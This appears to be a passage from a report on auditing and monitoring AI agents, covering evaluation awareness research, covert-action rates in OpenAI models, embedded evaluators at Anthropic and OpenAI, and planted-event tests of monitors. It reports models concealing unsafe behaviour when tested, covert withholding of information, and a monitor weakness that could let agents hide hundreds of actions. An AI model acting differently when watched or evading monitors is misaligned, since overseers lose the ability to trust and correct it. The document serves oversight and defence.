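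The operator can reduce this problem by requiring a new review after certain changes, such as a new model, a credential that gives access to more data, or permission to write where the agent could previously only read. Minor changes could wait for the next scheduled audit, because staff might stop reporting changes if every one triggered a review.

### Models that behave differently when tested

An audit can mislead if the agent's model behaves differently during tests, even when the agent has not changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models may do this. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

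The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal state. Researchers first look for a consistent difference between the model's internal activations on test prompts and on ordinary prompts. They then add or subtract that difference while the model is running, which is called steering, and check whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the difference affects behaviour and is more than a by-product of the prompt.

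*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied this method to six open models from four families, with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. It also measured whether the models wrote that they were being tested. A model can register a test internally without mentioning it, so a monitor that searches the model's text for such remarks could miss these cases. In versions of Olmo saved at different stages of training, evaluation awareness was present before developers trained the model to follow instructions. It grew during training on example answers and then stayed stable, but the effects of steering became stronger at every stage.

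These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the signal may not be a single thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work in which Devbunova questions whether some experiments merely detect the format of test prompts, such as a multiple-choice layout. A model could react to the layout without any notion of being watched.

Studies also differ on whether testing makes models look safer or less safe than they are in normal use. According to *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues found that models tended to conceal unsafe behaviour under evaluation. Pan and colleagues found that models were more deceptive in benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversations, and that the gap grew with model size. An auditor therefore can't correct a test result by adding a fixed margin.

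The problem also affects tests of leading models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they secretly work against their developers. The two companies trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against such behaviour, then measured the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted these results.

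A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but does so in 2% of the rest. The measured rate of covert action would be 0.4%. If the model never suspects a test during ordinary work, the rate there would be 2%, five times as high.

Models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. Continuous oversight is less affected by this than periodic audits because it covers real work, but a model may wrongly believe that real work is a test, as Claude did when it broke into real companies. Auditors should therefore examine logs of ordinary tasks as well as run their own tests, and should be wary if the model behaves very differently in the two.

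### What current rules ask for

Laws and voluntary agreements are adding both kinds of check, mostly for the companies that build powerful models:

- **Illinois** will require yearly independent audits from 2028.
- **California** is taking a different approach with a registry of auditors. A registry can help a company find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't by itself make audits more frequent or thorough.
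- **The White House accord** of September 2026 commits the companies that signed it to working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.
- **The EU AI Act** comes closest to continuous oversight. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, suppliers will have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them and generally keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

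The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not fit well with a yearly audit. An operator that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence of about half of the year's short events before the auditor arrived.

Most companies that run an ordinary office agent fall outside these rules. They can still follow the advice of NIST, NSA and CISA to rehearse incident response and work with independent auditors and evaluators. Finding a standard to audit against may be harder, since ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's researchers found no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools. Without one, two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the same monitor is good enough.

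### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This combines features of an audit and continuous oversight, because the evaluators are outsiders who stay long enough to see how the company works. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

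Outside evaluators used to see much less. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model miss harm that occurs during development or internal use. Such tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. The Hugging Face break-in supports the paper's argument, since it happened during internal testing. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the paper.

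METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an approach between continuous oversight and periodic audits. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, without waiting for a new product. But METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

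Anthropic has since gone furthest towards meeting the pledge. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk teams. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks they were justified.

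Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval before it publishes. Accenture, a consultancy, is also an evaluator, and its AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but Anthropic itself lists financial independence as something an evaluator needs.

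OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
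- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This work is valuable, but the assessors do not have employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must inform OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, technical feasibility or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

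OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations. It says that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet the September pledge. He is right on both counts. An employee who wanted to warn an assessor about a problem would have good reason to hesitate if OpenAI had to hear about the conversation first.

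The Illinois audits and the embedded evaluators could make up for each other's weaknesses. A yearly auditor may see too little of the company to know which records to request, but the company can't cancel the audit because the law requires it. An embedded evaluator can follow a problem for months, but both companies choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement. There may also be too few qualified people for either approach. METR is now working at both companies, although it once explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

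### Dividing the work between operators and auditors

Operators are better placed to run monitors, while auditors are better placed to check whether the monitors work. A review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system supports this division. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

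OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An audit contract should include a second visit to check them. It should also settle in advance what the auditor may publish. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

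**Testing the monitors with planted events.** The auditor arranges harmless events that look like real trouble, and tells only the few people who need to know. For the GitHub assistant, these might be:

| Planted event | What should happen | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's token appears at an unfamiliar network address | The identity system raises an alert and software revokes the token | Minutes until the token stops working |
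| A fake customer file goes to a server the auditor controls | The gateway holds the transfer | Whether any of the file arrives |
| The assistant copies a secret in five steps, each of which the rules allow | The monitor flags the sequence | The step at which it raises the alert |
| The monitor stops sending signals | Software pauses the assistant | Calls the assistant makes before the pause |

The auditor should script these tool calls instead of asking the model to misbehave. A model that recognises the test might refuse, and the auditor would then learn nothing about the monitor. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems for such attacks only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

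Planted events also give a rough estimate of how many real ones staff have missed. Suppose staff find 15 of 20 planted events, or 75%, and six real ones in the same period. If real events are about as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about eight in total (6 ÷ 0.75), so staff missed about two. With only 20 planted events the estimate is imprecise, and a total anywhere from seven to twelve is plausible. The estimate will also be too low if real attackers hide better than the auditor does.

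**Inspecting how permissions grew.** Monitoring staff see each change as it happens and may find every one reasonable. An auditor can compare the agent's effective authority with what it was a year ago and trace how each addition came about. The assistant's record might look like this:

| Change since the last audit | Who approved it, and why | What the auditor recommends |
|---|---|---|
| March: may comment on any issue in its repository | The owner, after 300 tasks without a violation | Keep it |
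| June: may write code | A developer clicked "always allow" during a build fix | Go back to short leases |
| September: can read every repository | Nobody; a new tool server brought its own key | Replace the key at once |

A weekly comparison with the approved list might miss the September change, because the new key belongs to the tool server. The auditor would find it by working out the assistant's effective authority again.

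Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to disprove them. An operator and its auditor could do the same on a smaller scale. For example, the operator might claim that its monitor covers every agent, and the auditor could then search the network logs for agents missing from the registry.

The operator has to keep at least the short log entries for longer than the time between audits. With yearly audits, keeping them for 15 months would leave some margin. The auditor should choose which records to examine, and should report to someone other than the agent's owner. A small company that can't afford an outside auditor could ask an engineer from another team to plant a few test events each quarter. That engineer would be less independent, but could still find a broken alert months before the next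 yearly audit.
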